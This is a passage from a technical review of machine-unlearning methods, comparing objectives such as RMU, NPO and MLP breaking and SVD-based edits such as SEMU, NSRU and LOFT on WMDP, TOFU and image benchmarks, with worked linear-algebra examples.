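Here h and h₀ are the current and original outputs of an MLP, before the network adds them to the hidden state. The loss is 1 for an unchanged output and 0 for a perpendicular one, and the max stops training from pushing the output past perpendicular. Sondej and Yang chose MLP outputs because earlier research had located most factual knowledge in the MLPs. Using these outputs instead of the hidden state improved the trade-off between forgetting and damage by 40 per cent.

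MLP breaking requires the user to choose the layers and a retain term, which penalises changes to the hidden states on retain texts. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, layers 6 to 12 worked best. Sondej and Yang also had to exempt the marker that opens every text, because disturbing it would have disrupted harmless texts too. The method can still do broad damage, as its results on hazardous biology show.

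### Utility costs on Llama 3.1 8B

In May 2026, Xiao and colleagues published results for several of these objectives on the same model. Their forget sets were short factual sentences based on 203 computer-security questions and 144 biology questions from WMDP, and their retain texts came from the same fields. They trained each model until its accuracy on the target was near the 25 per cent expected from guessing, provided its general knowledge remained reasonable. Accuracy here is the average probability the model gives to the right option, so it also reflects partial knowledge.

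RMU reduced the model's accuracy on the security questions from 57.6 to 28.7 per cent, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.1 to 52.8 per cent. Both tests have four options per question, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. The model's lead over guessing fell from 32.6 to 3.7 points on the security questions, a loss of 89 per cent, and from 40.1 to 27.8 points on MMLU, a loss of 31 per cent.

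| Objective | Security: target accuracy | Security: MMLU | Security: WikiText loss | Biology: target accuracy | Biology: MMLU | Biology: WikiText loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 65.1 | 1.00 | 64.0 | 65.1 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 25.1 | 61.3 | 1.50 | 29.0 | 56.1 | 1.53 |
| NPO | 23.9 | 60.6 | 1.58 | 25.9 | 51.9 | 1.42 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 52.8 | 1.21 | 26.7 | 45.5 | 1.30 |
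| MLP breaking | 27.3 | 61.8 | 1.13 | 29.9 | 58.7 | 1.36 |

The WikiText columns give the model's loss on Wikipedia text as a multiple of its value before unlearning. Gradient ascent and NPO did the most damage by this measure, and RMU did the most by MMLU. Xiao and colleagues stopped each method at a different WikiText loss, so the table does not compare the objectives at equal damage. All of the objectives reduced general ability, and unlearning biology reduced it more than unlearning security did.

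The loss in general performance also depends on choices that an objective doesn't specify. In Li and colleagues' experiment on Zephyr, the first version of RMU lowered the MMLU score by only 1.5 points. That experiment used a different model, forget texts of a different length and a different retain set, and nobody has established which of these differences matters most.

These objectives remove very little hazardous knowledge under a strict limit on damage. Sondej and Yang tuned gradient difference and Circuit Breakers to stop once the WikiText loss had risen by 0.1 per cent, and neither lowered accuracy on the target by more than one percentage point. Sondej and colleagues compared gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU with their own method, RepSelect, under the divergence limit of 0.01. Only RepSelect made meaningful progress on hazardous biology. The best of the older objectives matched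 it at suppressing abusive answers about animals, at least before any fine-tuning. This suggests that suppressing a habit does much less damage than suppressing a body of knowledge.

Unlearning does the most damage to knowledge close to the target. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller Llama 3.2 3B to unlearn facts about real people. Gradient difference, RMU and NPO all reduced accuracy on the target questions to zero. Accuracy on the facts the model should have kept fell from 89 per cent to 81 with gradient difference, 78 with RMU and 56 with NPO, although Zhang and colleagues had designed NPO to limit damage. A model that knew nothing would get some of the multiple-choice target questions right by guessing, so the models that scored zero must have avoided the right options or failed to choose any.

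RMU's 28.7 per cent doesn't raise that suspicion, but it cannot rule out suppression either.

### Why strength is not enough

Objectives like these specify what should happen to an output or an activation, and their settings mostly control how strongly training enforces it. The gradient determines which weights change. Sondej and Yang give the example "The capital of France is Paris". A model can make "Paris" less likely by losing the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the rule that a name should follow "is". An objective that only measures the probability of "Paris" rewards all three equally.

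They then compared the weight change that unlearns this sentence with the one that unlearns "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The cosine similarity was 0.84, so a step that unlearns Paris also unlearns Madrid, 84 per cent as strongly. For a single token, the gradient is an outer product, so the similarity of two weight changes is the similarity of their output gradients multiplied by that of their input activations. Both must be high to give 0.84. The activations for the two sentences were nearly the same, and the output gradients were similar too, because most of what the network represents at that point (a country, a capital, a name about to follow) is common to both facts.

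A retain term can repair this damage only after it occurs, and only for the texts the term includes. Sondej and Yang found that such repairs are slow and take a lot of compute, because the original weights came from very long training. RMU and MLP breaking let the user choose the layers, but this control is coarse. The MLPs in layers 6 to 12 of Llama 3.1 8B hold about 1.2 billion weights, and within them the objective doesn't distinguish directions that carry hazardous details from directions that carry ordinary biology. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the same criticism of RMU and related methods, which disturb activations without regard to which features are affected.

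Sondej and colleagues conclude that changing the training objective alone will not make forgetting last, because that depends on which directions in the network's activations the edit affects. To control this, a developer has to find the directions that represent the target before changing any weights.

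## Locating the target with singular value decomposition

A developer who uses SVD to find these directions must decide which matrix to decompose, whether to subtract the average first, and whether to delete the resulting directions, train within them or protect them. The calculation is the same each time, so the results depend on these decisions.

### Which matrix to decompose

Most methods decompose activations. The developer runs the forget examples through the model, records the vector that enters a chosen layer, and stacks these vectors into a matrix. Its leading directions are the ones along which the vectors are largest. They summarise the forget examples well, but the matrix contains no information about whether harmless inputs produce activations along the same directions. The leading directions of a matrix built from retain examples show where an edit would do damage, but not where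 the target is.

SEMU, the image method mentioned earlier, decomposes gradients, which depend on the answer as well as the input. Each token contributes the outer product gaᵀ to a layer's gradient, so a token with a small output gradient g contributes little. With the usual training loss, g is small when the model predicts a token with near certainty. Routine words such as "of" therefore add little to the matrix, which helps, but a fact that the model has memorised perfectly may also add little.

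A developer can also decompose the weight matrix itself, which requires no examples. Its leading directions are those the layer amplifies most, whatever the input. To connect them with a particular target, the developer still has to compare them with activations or gradients from the forget set.

### Size, specificity and the mean

Suppose a layer's input has only two entries. Two forget examples produce the activations (3, 1) and (3, −1), and a benign example produces (3, 0). All three have the same first entry, so only the second entry distinguishes the forget examples from the benign one.

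The two forget activations form the rows of a matrix. The squares in the first column add up to 18 and those in the second to 2, and the columns are perpendicular, so the singular values are √18 and √2, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first direction accounts for 18/20, or 90 per cent, of the total squared size, so a developer who targets only the leading direction would delete it. This would remove the benign activation entirely and leave only the part of the forget activations that is specific to the forget set.

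Subtracting the mean first, which statisticians call centring, changes the top direction SVD finds to (0, 1). The mean of the forget activations is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which both lie along that direction. Deleting it leaves the benign activation unchanged and makes both forget activations identical to it.

| | Forget example 1 | Forget example 2 | Benign example |
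|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |
| After deleting the leading direction found without centring | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| After deleting the leading direction found with centring | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |

Centring doesn't always help, because the mean can contain the target direction. Suppose the forget activations are (1, 3) and (−1, 3) and the benign one is (1, 0). The large second entry that the forget examples share now distinguishes them from the benign one. Without centring, SVD ranks (0, 1) first, and deleting that direction leaves the benign activation unchanged. Centring subtracts the mean (0, 3), so SVD selects (1, 0) instead, which is the direction of the benign activation.

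SVD ranks directions by size, so a large direction may be specific to the target or common to everything the model processes. Sondej and colleagues found that the largest directions in their biology forget set were the common kind. Centring the data replaces distance from zero with spread around the mean, but neither measure uses any harmless data.

*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) compares the two sets directly. To remove a class from an image classifier, the method takes the class's mean activation and subtracts the part that a combination of the retained classes' means can reproduce. It then deletes the remaining direction, with a weaker edit in early layers, where classes share more features. In the second example above, this procedure finds the right direction, (0, 1). In the first, the forget mean and the benign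 activation are both (3, 0), so nothing remains after the subtraction, and the method skips any class whose remainder is close to zero. Comparing means can therefore miss a target that appears only as spread around the mean.

### Deleting forget directions

Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, decompose the activations of both sets, without centring, and delete what the forget set doesn't share with the retain set. They remove classes from image classifiers. At each layer they compute one set of directions from the forget images and another from the retain images, and give every direction a weight between 0 and 1:

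λᵢ = ασᵢ² / [(α − 1)σᵢ² + (σ₁² + … + σ_R²)]

If α = 1, the weight is the direction's share of the squared size. A larger α moves all the weights towards 1. Adding up λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ over the forget directions gives a matrix P_f, and doing the same for the retain directions gives P_r. The edited layer has the weights

W′ = W[I − (I − P_r)P_f]

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Reading from the right, P_f picks out the part of the input that lies along forget directions, and I − P_r drops whatever the retain directions account for. The edit subtracts the rest.

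In the first example, the benign activation gives the direction (1, 0) a retain weight of 1, so the edit leaves it unchanged even though it is the largest forget direction. The specific direction, (0, 1), accounts for only 10 per cent of the forget activations' squared size. With α = 1 the edit removes a tenth of it, and with α = 100 it removes 92 per cent. Kodge and colleagues therefore search for a value of α for each set, choosing the pair with the highest product of accuracy on the retained classes and error rate on the forgotten one.

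On ImageNet, ten separate runs each removed a different class from a vision transformer, an image model whose architecture resembles a language model's. Each run needed about 1,500 images. On average, accuracy on the removed class fell from 80.6 to 0.2 per cent, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 80.0 to 78.5 per cent.

Average accuracy over the retained classes hides damage to those similar to the removed class. When Kodge and colleagues removed the Tibetan terrier, one of ImageNet's 118 dog breeds, accuracy on the five classes that the model most often confused with it fell from 80.8 to 54.4 per cent in a transformer and from 63.6 to 14.4 per cent in an older type of network. Accuracy over all retained classes fell by only about one point in the transformer and three in the older network.

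The protection also depends on what the retain set contains. A smaller experiment with ten classes removed cats from the model and left one other class out of the retain set in each run. Accuracy on dogs, the class most similar to cats, fell by 13.7 points when dogs were left out, while no other class lost more than 1.7 points when it was left out.

Kodge and colleagues caution that their method needs forget and retain activations to differ clearly, as they do when the target is a whole class. *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* (2026) tests a harder case, forgetting a random tenth of the training images. Its method normally deletes the leading forget directions without using the retain set, but here it switches to the directions with small singular values because the two sets are so similar. The edited network still misclassified only 1.5 per cent of the forgotten images, compared with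 5.2 per cent for a network retrained without them.

ESC also uses forget data alone. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *ESC*, decompose the features of the forget images, the vectors that enter an image classifier's final layer. They don't subtract the mean. They then delete the first p per cent of the directions and pass only the remainder to the final layer:

h′ = U_P U_Pᵀ h

Here h is the original feature vector, and the columns of U_P are the directions that survive.

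The damage ESC did to the retained classes varied widely. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, a vision transformer's test accuracy on the removed classes fell from 90.3 per cent to almost zero, while its accuracy on the retained classes stayed at about 90 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a different network's accuracy on the retained classes fell from 79.7 to 74.2 per cent. One would expect some harm, because ESC deletes the largest direction without centring, which is the edit that wiped out the benign activation in the first example. The features of different classes also overlap heavily. In the network Lee and colleagues examined, the cosine similarity between any two classes was above 0.5.

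A likely reason ESC does so little damage is that a classifier only compares scores. If a shared component adds about the same amount to every class's score, deleting it doesn't change which class scores highest. Language models have to produce fluent text from the components that remain, so success with image classes is weak evidence that the same edit would be safe in a language model.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the features still contained information about the removed class. They froze each network, trained a new final layer on its features and measured accuracy on the forget images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy was 98 per cent with the original network's features. It was still 87 per cent after SalUn, a method that changes only the weights to which the forget loss is most sensitive. After ESC it was 8.5 per cent, well below the 41 per cent for a network retrained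 without the class.

The retrained network scores 41 per cent because features learned from other classes also help it recognise the missing one. ESC removes some of those features too. That helps if the goal is to make the class unrecognisable, but it removes too much if the goal is to match a retrained model. Lee and colleagues' gentler variant, ESC-T, trains a mask to switch off individual entries of the directions. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy on the retained classes to 76.7 per cent, but on CIFAR-10 the new final layer recovered the removed class with 29 per cent accuracy. Neither variant changes the layers before the deletion, so anyone with the weights can still read the class from the earlier activations.

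### Confining the edit to a region

Deleting a direction changes the layer's output for every input with a component along that direction. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026), a method developed for image models, instead trains the layer and uses SVD to identify where training may freely change the layer's response.

The method subtracts the mean μ from the forget activations and keeps the k leading directions of the result. Along each direction, it records the range of the forget activations, excluding the lowest and highest 5 per cent. These ranges form a box in which the edit can act freely. Margins on both sides of the box extend as far as the forget and retain activations reach. If no retain data is available, the user sets the width of the margins.

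Suppose training changes the layer's weights by ΔW and its bias, a constant vector that the layer adds to its output, by Δb. The output for an input x then changes by

ΔWx + Δb = (ΔWμ + Δb) + ΔW_f z_f + ΔW_r z_r

The vector z_f contains the coordinates of x − μ along the k leading directions, and z_r contains its coordinates along the others. ΔW_f and ΔW_r are the parts of the weight change that act on z_f and z_r, respectively. BARRIER penalises the change at the mean, ΔWμ + Δb, and the change along the other directions, ΔW_r, but it penalises the change along the leading directions, ΔW_f, only in the margins.

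Miksa and colleagues use interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, to cover a whole margin and not just sampled points. Suppose there is one leading direction, and the upper margin runs from the edge of the box at 1 to 3. If the edit changes the output by w per unit of distance, the change across the margin ranges from w to 3w. The penalty is the sum of the squares of these two values, w² + 9w² = 10w².

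No penalty applies inside the box, but a linear edit can't be strong at 0.9 and absent at 1.1. Miksa and colleagues prove that the penalty also limits how far the output can move inside the box, so stronger protection leaves less room for erasure. Harmless activations inside the box have no direct protection. Centring also causes a problem when the mean carries the target, as it does for (1, 3) and (−1, 3), because BARRIER then penalises the change that would remove the target.

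Miksa and colleagues combined the penalty with random relabelling to stop Stable Diffusion, an image generator, from producing nudity. On 4,703 test prompts, detections by a nudity classifier fell from 743 to 17. In Flux, a newer generator, they fell from 605 to 171. The statistical distance between generated and real images, for which lower is better, rose from 14.1 to 16.6 in Stable Diffusion and from 21.3 to 31.1 in Flux.

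Their mathematical guarantee limits only how far the protected responses can move. They acknowledge that it does not ensure the target is gone. In Stable Diffusion, three attacks designed to bring nudity back succeeded in 38, 17 and 14 per cent of attempts, compared with 3 per cent without an attack. These rates are low for a method that does not train against attacks, but they show that at least some of the target survived.

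### Protecting the directions that the retain set uses

A developer can also decompose only the retain activations and leave the search for the target to training. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, do this for language models with a method called NSRU. They put the leading retain directions into the columns of a matrix U and train a LoRA edit that acts only on the rest of the input:

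W′h = Wh + s·BA(I − UUᵀ)h

B and A are the two thin matrices that LoRA trains, and s is a fixed scale. The factor I − UUᵀ removes the protected part of the activation h before the edit acts on it. If h lies entirely within the protected directions, the edit doesn't change the layer's output, whatever the values of B and A. This technique is called null-space projection. The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors it maps to zero, and here the edit may use only directions in which the retain activations have little or no component.

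In the first example, the benign activation (3, 0) makes (1, 0) the protected direction. The edit then receives (0, 1) and (0, −1) from the forget examples and (0, 0) from the benign one. Centring would remove this protection, because subtracting the mean from a single benign activation leaves zero, which has no direction. Ju and colleagues also leave the mean in, because their projection acts on raw activations. Centring can help find what varies within the forget set, but an edit that should leave harmless inputs unchanged also has to protect their mean.

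In practice the protection is approximate. Ju and colleagues record one activation per retain text at each layer they edit. From these they compute at most 128 directions, and they protect enough of them to account for 90 per cent of the squared size that all the computed directions cover. They then train the model to give a safe replacement answer and to avoid the original one, and they also include an ordinary retain term.

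On WMDP, NSRU lowered Zephyr's accuracy on hazardous biology from 63.6 to 27.3 per cent, close to guessing. Accuracy fell only from 57.7 to 56.5 per cent on MMLU, and from 64.9 to 63.9 per cent on neighbouring subjects such as college biology and genetics. These are good results, but the comparison with other methods is less informative than it looks, because the settings for RMU were probably poor. In Ju and colleagues' biology run, MMLU accuracy after RMU was 23 per cent, whereas Li and colleagues reported 57 per cent with RMU on the same model.

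In an experiment on TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the projection with ordinary LoRA lowered the model's usefulness score from 0.69 to 0.61. Keeping the projection but dropping the retain term lowered the score to zero, so the retain term mattered more than the projection for keeping the model useful. A plausible explanation is that the projection protects at most 128 directions, estimated from one token per text, while a layer's input has 4,096 dimensions in this model, which leaves much of what the model uses unprotected.

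Ju and colleagues tested whether other prompts would bring the knowledge back. When they translated the WMDP questions or wrapped them in jailbreak prompts, accuracy was at most 26.6 per cent in biology and 29.5 per cent in computer security. They didn't test fine-tuning.

### Checking the location against planted knowledge

An edit can score well on a benchmark without reaching the weights that held the knowledge. Comparing one location method with another doesn't show which weights those were, since both methods could be wrong. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore planted knowledge in weights they had chosen.

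The researchers continued pretraining two open-weight language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with text about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights, which excluded the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks. Ordinary text could update every weight. For text about an invented person, the researchers set the gradient to zero outside the weights assigned to that person's group. With only 1 or 2 per cent of the weights per group, the models didn't memorise enough to be useful.

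Afterwards, the researchers kept only the people whose details the models could recite. Three groups became the forget set and three the retain set, so the forget set was planted in 15 per cent of the eligible weights. The details to remove were email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. The forget and retain questions always covered different types of detail, because some methods performed poorly when the types matched.

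The researchers then measured how much each unlearning method had changed each weight. Their localisation score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the planted location ranks above a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. They tried ranking the weights in several ways, such as by the size of the change or by whether it reversed the planting, and reported the best result for each method.

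They scored these methods:

- AlphaEdit changes selected MLP layers and, like NSRU, uses null-space projection to protect other knowledge.
- MemFlex uses gradients to choose modules in which the forget and retain sets differ.
- SimNPO can change any weight and makes no attempt to locate the target.
- OracleGrad, a reference method, applies gradient difference only to the weights that hold the forget set.

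For email addresses in the smaller model, the results were:

| Method | Localisation score | Forget answers: tokens still correct | Retain answers: tokens still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63% | 59% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 37% | 98% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 18% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 2% | 100% |

The localisation scores hardly changed with the type of detail or the size of the model. AlphaEdit and MemFlex stayed at 0.500 or 0.501, SimNPO between 0.512 and 0.516, and OracleGrad between 0.910 and 0.915.

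SimNPO largely stopped the model from reciting the addresses, but it spread its changes almost evenly over planted and other weights, even though it could have concentrated them on the planted ones. When Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on details of other invented people, the OracleGrad model leaked the fewest of the forgotten email addresses. This suggests that editing the right weights makes unlearning last longer, although SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad to leaking phone and licence numbers.

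AlphaEdit's score of 0.500 is harder to interpret. Its projection mixes the entries in each row of the weight change, so an edit spreads over the whole row and can't single out weights scattered at random, even if it finds the right direction in activation space. NSRU would face the same problem. Boglioni and colleagues also planted knowledge in whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised it about as well as they did with scattered weights. That version would be a fairer test of methods that edit directions, but the published scores come from the version with scattered weights.

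The other columns of the table are better evidence against AlphaEdit, since the method damaged the retain answers as much as the forget answers. While tuning it, Boglioni and colleagues found that AlphaEdit couldn't separate the two sets when both used the same question-and-answer format, because their activations overlapped too much. With that much overlap, protecting every direction that the retain set uses would leave little of the target to edit, and protecting fewer would let the edit affect both sets.

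## SEMU step by step, and the choice of rank

AlphaEdit and NSRU need a retain set to find the directions they protect. SEMU, a method for image models by Sendera and colleagues, can work from the forget set alone. In each layer, it decomposes the gradient of the forget loss, keeps the directions with the largest singular values, and trains a small matrix that can change the layer only along those directions. The number of directions it keeps determines how many parameters it trains and how much it can remove.

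### How SEMU edits a layer

For a layer with weight matrix A, the procedure is:

1. Run the forget set through the original model and add up the layer's gradients to get a matrix G.
2. Subtract the part of G that points along the existing weights: G⊥ = G − (⟨G, A⟩ / ‖A‖²) A. Here ⟨G, A⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A.
3. Decompose the result: G⊥ = UΣVᵀ.
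4. Find the smallest r for which the explained variance e_r reaches a threshold γ, which the user sets between 0 and 1.
5. Replace A with A + U_r R V_rᵀ, where R is an r × r matrix that starts at zero, and train only R.

R starts at zero, so the model's behaviour doesn't change until training begins. Training uses random relabelling, which for an image generator means learning to treat the unwanted prompt like some other prompt. The retain term is optional.

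A layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. With r = 64, R has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, so SEMU trains one number for every 4,096 weights. LoRA would train 524,288 numbers at the same rank, because it also learns its directions. SEMU computes its directions at the start and keeps them fixed.

This saving applies to the numbers that SEMU trains. Sendera and colleagues write that SEMU alters less than 1 per cent of a model's weights, but the product U_r R V_rᵀ usually has no zero entries, so almost every weight in an edited layer changes. Even in a rank-one edit with u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.8, 0.6), the single trained number changes all four entries of a 2 × 2 matrix.

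Sendera and colleagues subtract G's component along A to limit the damage to what the model already knows, but this gives little protection. The subtraction treats A as one long list of numbers and removes only one direction out of 16.8 million, the one that scales all the weights together. It doesn't take into account how the layer responds to harmless inputs. Training can even restore the component, because R can take any value. For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and G has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). The subtraction leaves the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). If SEMU keeps both directions, R can produce any 2 × 2 edit, including a multiple of A.

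The directions also come from a different loss than the one SEMU trains on. G is the gradient for making the correct labels less likely, while R is trained to make particular wrong labels more likely. If raising those labels' likelihood requires a direction SEMU didn't keep, training can't use it.

### What the threshold measures

If the singular values are 10, 5, 2 and 1, a threshold of 0.75 keeps one direction, 0.9 keeps two, 0.97 keeps three and 1 keeps all four. A single threshold can therefore give a different rank in each layer, depending on how widely the layer's gradient is spread across directions. Setting one threshold is easier than choosing r by hand for dozens of layers.

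Sendera and colleagues use the Eckart–Young result to show that the directions SEMU keeps give the best approximation of the gradient at that rank. The proof doesn't address forgetting or damage, and harmless inputs may share a large direction, as in the earlier example with two forget vectors. A threshold of 0.95 means that the edit can reproduce 95 per cent of the gradient's squared size, not that it can reach 95 per cent of the unwanted knowledge.

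### Whole classes and random images

Sendera and colleagues measure forgetting by unlearning accuracy. For a classifier, this is the percentage of forget images it misclassifies. For an image generator, it is the percentage of images made from the unwanted prompt that a separate classifier doesn't recognise as the removed class. They compare SEMU with SalUn, which trains half the weights in most of these experiments and uses the retain set.

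| Target | SEMU without retain data | SEMU with retain data | SalUn | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | 99.83 | 99.99 | 99.91 | 100 |
| Random 10% of CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 2.85 | 5.24 |
| Random 10% of CIFAR-100 | 2.53 | 2.93 | 27.53 | 26.47 |
| Random 50% of CIFAR-100 | 3.80 | 7.92 | 26.17 | 32.69 |
| Airplanes, small image generator | 95.6 | 100 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Ten classes, one at a time, Stable Diffusion (average) | 83.8 | 94.9 | 99.8 | not reported |

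These figures come from the preprint, which has the same abstract as the version Sendera and colleagues published at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference.

SEMU works well when the target is a whole class. It trained parameters equal in number to 0.87 per cent of the network's weights and used no retain data, yet test accuracy was 92.3 per cent, compared with 92.5 for the retrained model. Gradient ascent made the network forget the class just as thoroughly, but accuracy on the retained training images fell to 39 per cent.

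When the images to be forgotten are chosen at random, the goal is to match the retrained model's score, which is well below 100. A network that never saw a particular photograph of a fox can still recognise the fox because it has learned from other fox photographs. On a random tenth of CIFAR-100, the retrained model got 26.47 per cent of the forgotten images wrong, while SEMU got 2.53 per cent wrong. SEMU also got 2.61 per cent of the retained images wrong, so by this measure it treated the two sets alike. On a membership test, which predicts whether an image was in the training data, SEMU scored 8.8 and the retrained model scored 51.0.

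Sendera and colleagues emphasise that SEMU's test accuracy on CIFAR-100, 74.14 per cent, was almost identical to the retrained model's 74.13. This partly reflects how little SEMU forgot, since a method that leaves the model nearly unchanged will also preserve its test accuracy. Gradient ascent forgot about as little as SEMU, and its test accuracy was within 1.2 points of the retrained model's. SalUn came close to the right amount of forgetting, and its test accuracy fell to 67.8 per cent. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.6 to 0.95 and reported the best-performing model. If they judged performance by test accuracy, the search would have favoured models that forgot little.

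SEMU probably fails here because it adds up the gradients before decomposing them. By the end of training, the gradients over the whole training set nearly cancel out, which is why the weights have stopped moving. A random tenth of the images resembles the rest, so its gradients nearly cancel out too, and the directions that remain depend largely on which images were chosen. The gradients of a single class don't have to cancel out, because the other classes can balance them.

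Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, reran SEMU and found the same weakness. After unlearning a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the model still classified 100 per cent of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 94.6 per cent for a retrained model. On Tiny-ImageNet, by contrast, accuracy fell to about 6 per cent on the forgotten, retained and test images alike. Bai and colleagues were proposing a competing method and may not have found the best settings for SEMU, but it did not separate the forgotten images from the retained ones in either experiment.

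### Image generators and the limits of SEMU

Retain data matters more in image generators. When Sendera and colleagues removed airplanes from a small generator trained on CIFAR-10, unlearning accuracy rose from 95.6 per cent without retain data to 99.4 per cent with a small sample of it. The statistical distance between generated and real images fell from 16.9 to 13.9, compared with 11.2 for SalUn.

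In Stable Diffusion, SEMU averaged 83.8 per cent without retain data, so a classifier still recognised the removed class in about one image in six. Results ranged from 98 per cent for French horns to 64 per cent for chain saws. Retain data raised the average to 94.9 per cent, still below SalUn's 99.8. Image quality was also worse than SalUn's, with an average distance of 6.5 compared with 1.2. SEMU's average distance without retain data was 5.6, but this leaves out three of the ten classes. Sendera and colleagues also removed nudity from Stable Diffusion, but show only sample images. They note that image quality sometimes suffered without retain data.

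The SEMU paper acknowledges that the method works best when it keeps most of the nonzero singular values, which weakens the case for a very small edit. Stable Diffusion required γ = 1 in the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the image. Lower thresholds damaged the model's ability to associate one concept with another. The paper also warns that, without retain data, nothing stops the edit from altering directions that other tasks depend on.

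With γ = 1, the edit has the same rank as the gradient, which is low only if the forget set is small or repetitive. This could be a problem for language models. Sondej and colleagues used a forget set of 567 short biology texts, which would contain more than 4,096 tokens even if each text had only eight. Its gradient could therefore have full rank in a 4,096 × 4,096 layer. R would then be as large as A, and SEMU would save nothing. Sendera and colleagues leave language models and vision-language models to future work.

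*Open Vocabulary Domain Unlearning* (2026) later tested SEMU on removing a visual domain, such as sketches, from vision-language models. On the DomainNet data set, the leading directions of the different domains overlapped heavily, and SEMU did worse than the other methods. On PACS, where the domains are easier to tell apart, SEMU removed some of the target domain but still did worse than the others.

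There appears to be no published test of whether fine-tuning restores what SEMU removes. This is a serious gap because SEMU edits the largest components, which are the first to come back in other methods. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) gives some reason for concern. It fine-tuned unlearned versions of Stable Diffusion with Adam, a standard training algorithm, and the resulting images closely resembled the original model's. The unlearning methods it compared were about equally vulnerable.

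### When a target is low-rank

The rank of a layer's gradient depends on how alike the forget examples are. If they have nearly the same input activation and output gradient, their outer products are nearly multiples of one matrix, and the gradient, which is the sum of these products, has a rank of about one. If each example has a different activation and output gradient, the sum spreads over many directions. With 100 equal singular values, for instance, a threshold of 0.9 keeps 90 directions.

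A class is therefore the favourable case, since its images share a label and tend to produce similar activations. In *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (January 2026), Fang, Tao and colleagues measured how well the leading directions of the retained images' features separate a class from the rest of the data. They computed these directions from the features that enter a classifier's final layer, then measured how much of each image's features the directions failed to capture. In a model retrained without the forgotten class, the directions missed much more of that class than of the retained images, whereas in the original model they missed about the same amount of both. When the forgotten images were a random sample, the separation was weaker even after retraining.

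The clear separation thus appears in the retrained model, but a developer has to edit the original one. Fang and colleagues' method, LOFT, trains a set of directions to create the separation. The directions form the columns of a matrix U, and training minimises

J(U) = (share of forget variance that U keeps)² + (share of retain variance that U loses)²

LOFT then inserts UUᵀ just before the final layer, so the classifier receives only the part of the features that lies along these directions. Fang and colleagues used it to remove four of the 200 classes in Tiny-ImageNet from a vision transformer. Accuracy on the forgotten training images fell from 99.8 to 1.5 per cent, while test accuracy on the other classes fell from 74.5 to 74.3 per cent. In a separate run without the retain term, test accuracy on the other classes was 65.4 per cent, which again shows how much the retain data matters.

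Random images were harder to unlearn. LOFT lowered accuracy on 1,000 of them from 99.8 to 83.0 per cent, compared with 76.0 per cent for a retrained model. It also lowered test accuracy from 74.6 to 68.1 per cent, whereas retraining did not reduce it.

These results don't show that the unwanted knowledge is low-rank. In the four-class experiment, U had 250 columns and the features had 768 entries, so LOFT kept a small subspace and deleted the other 518 directions. SEMU instead confines its edit to a small subspace. LOFT also leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who has the model can remove the inserted matrix and recover the class.

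A body of hazardous knowledge probably resembles a random sample more than a class. The large gradient directions its texts share are mostly common to harmless texts too, and each specific detail probably needs its own directions. A small forget set can hide how many directions are needed, because the gradient's rank can't exceed the number of tokens in the set. A developer could check by adding new examples of the same knowledge and seeing whether the required rank keeps growing.

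### Where forgetting stops improving

In *QR-Erase*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) report a much lower rank. They decompose a weight change instead of a gradient. They fine-tune the model on the forget set with LoRA and record how each weight matrix changes, then do the same with the retain set. They remove the part of the forget-set change that lies along the leading directions of the retain-set change, then subtract the rest from the original weights.

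They compare SVD with pivoted QR, a faster way to find the directions. Pivoted QR picks the longest column of the matrix, removes that column's direction from all the others, and repeats with the longest column that remains. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix on a laptop processor, SVD took 278 seconds and pivoted QR took 92. The unlearned models performed about equally well, so the exact optimality of SVD made little difference.

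In representative experiments with speech models, forgetting stopped improving at rank 8 with SVD and at rank 10 with pivoted QR. Beyond these ranks, accuracy on the forget and retain sets changed by less than 1 per cent. LoRA limits the rank of the weight change from the start, but this only partly explains why such low ranks were enough, because the approximation to the weight change kept improving at higher ranks.

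Forgetting can also stop improving long before it is complete. Lizzo and Heck tried to remove arithmetic from Llama 3 70B while keeping its performance on MATH, a set of harder mathematical problems. The choice of layers to edit mattered far more than the method of decomposition. Editing every layer reduced arithmetic accuracy from 99.5 per cent to only 82.8 with SVD and 81.3 with pivoted QR. Editing only the layers that fine-tuning had changed more than average reduced it to about 20 per cent with either method, while MATH accuracy fell from 50.5 per cent to 48.

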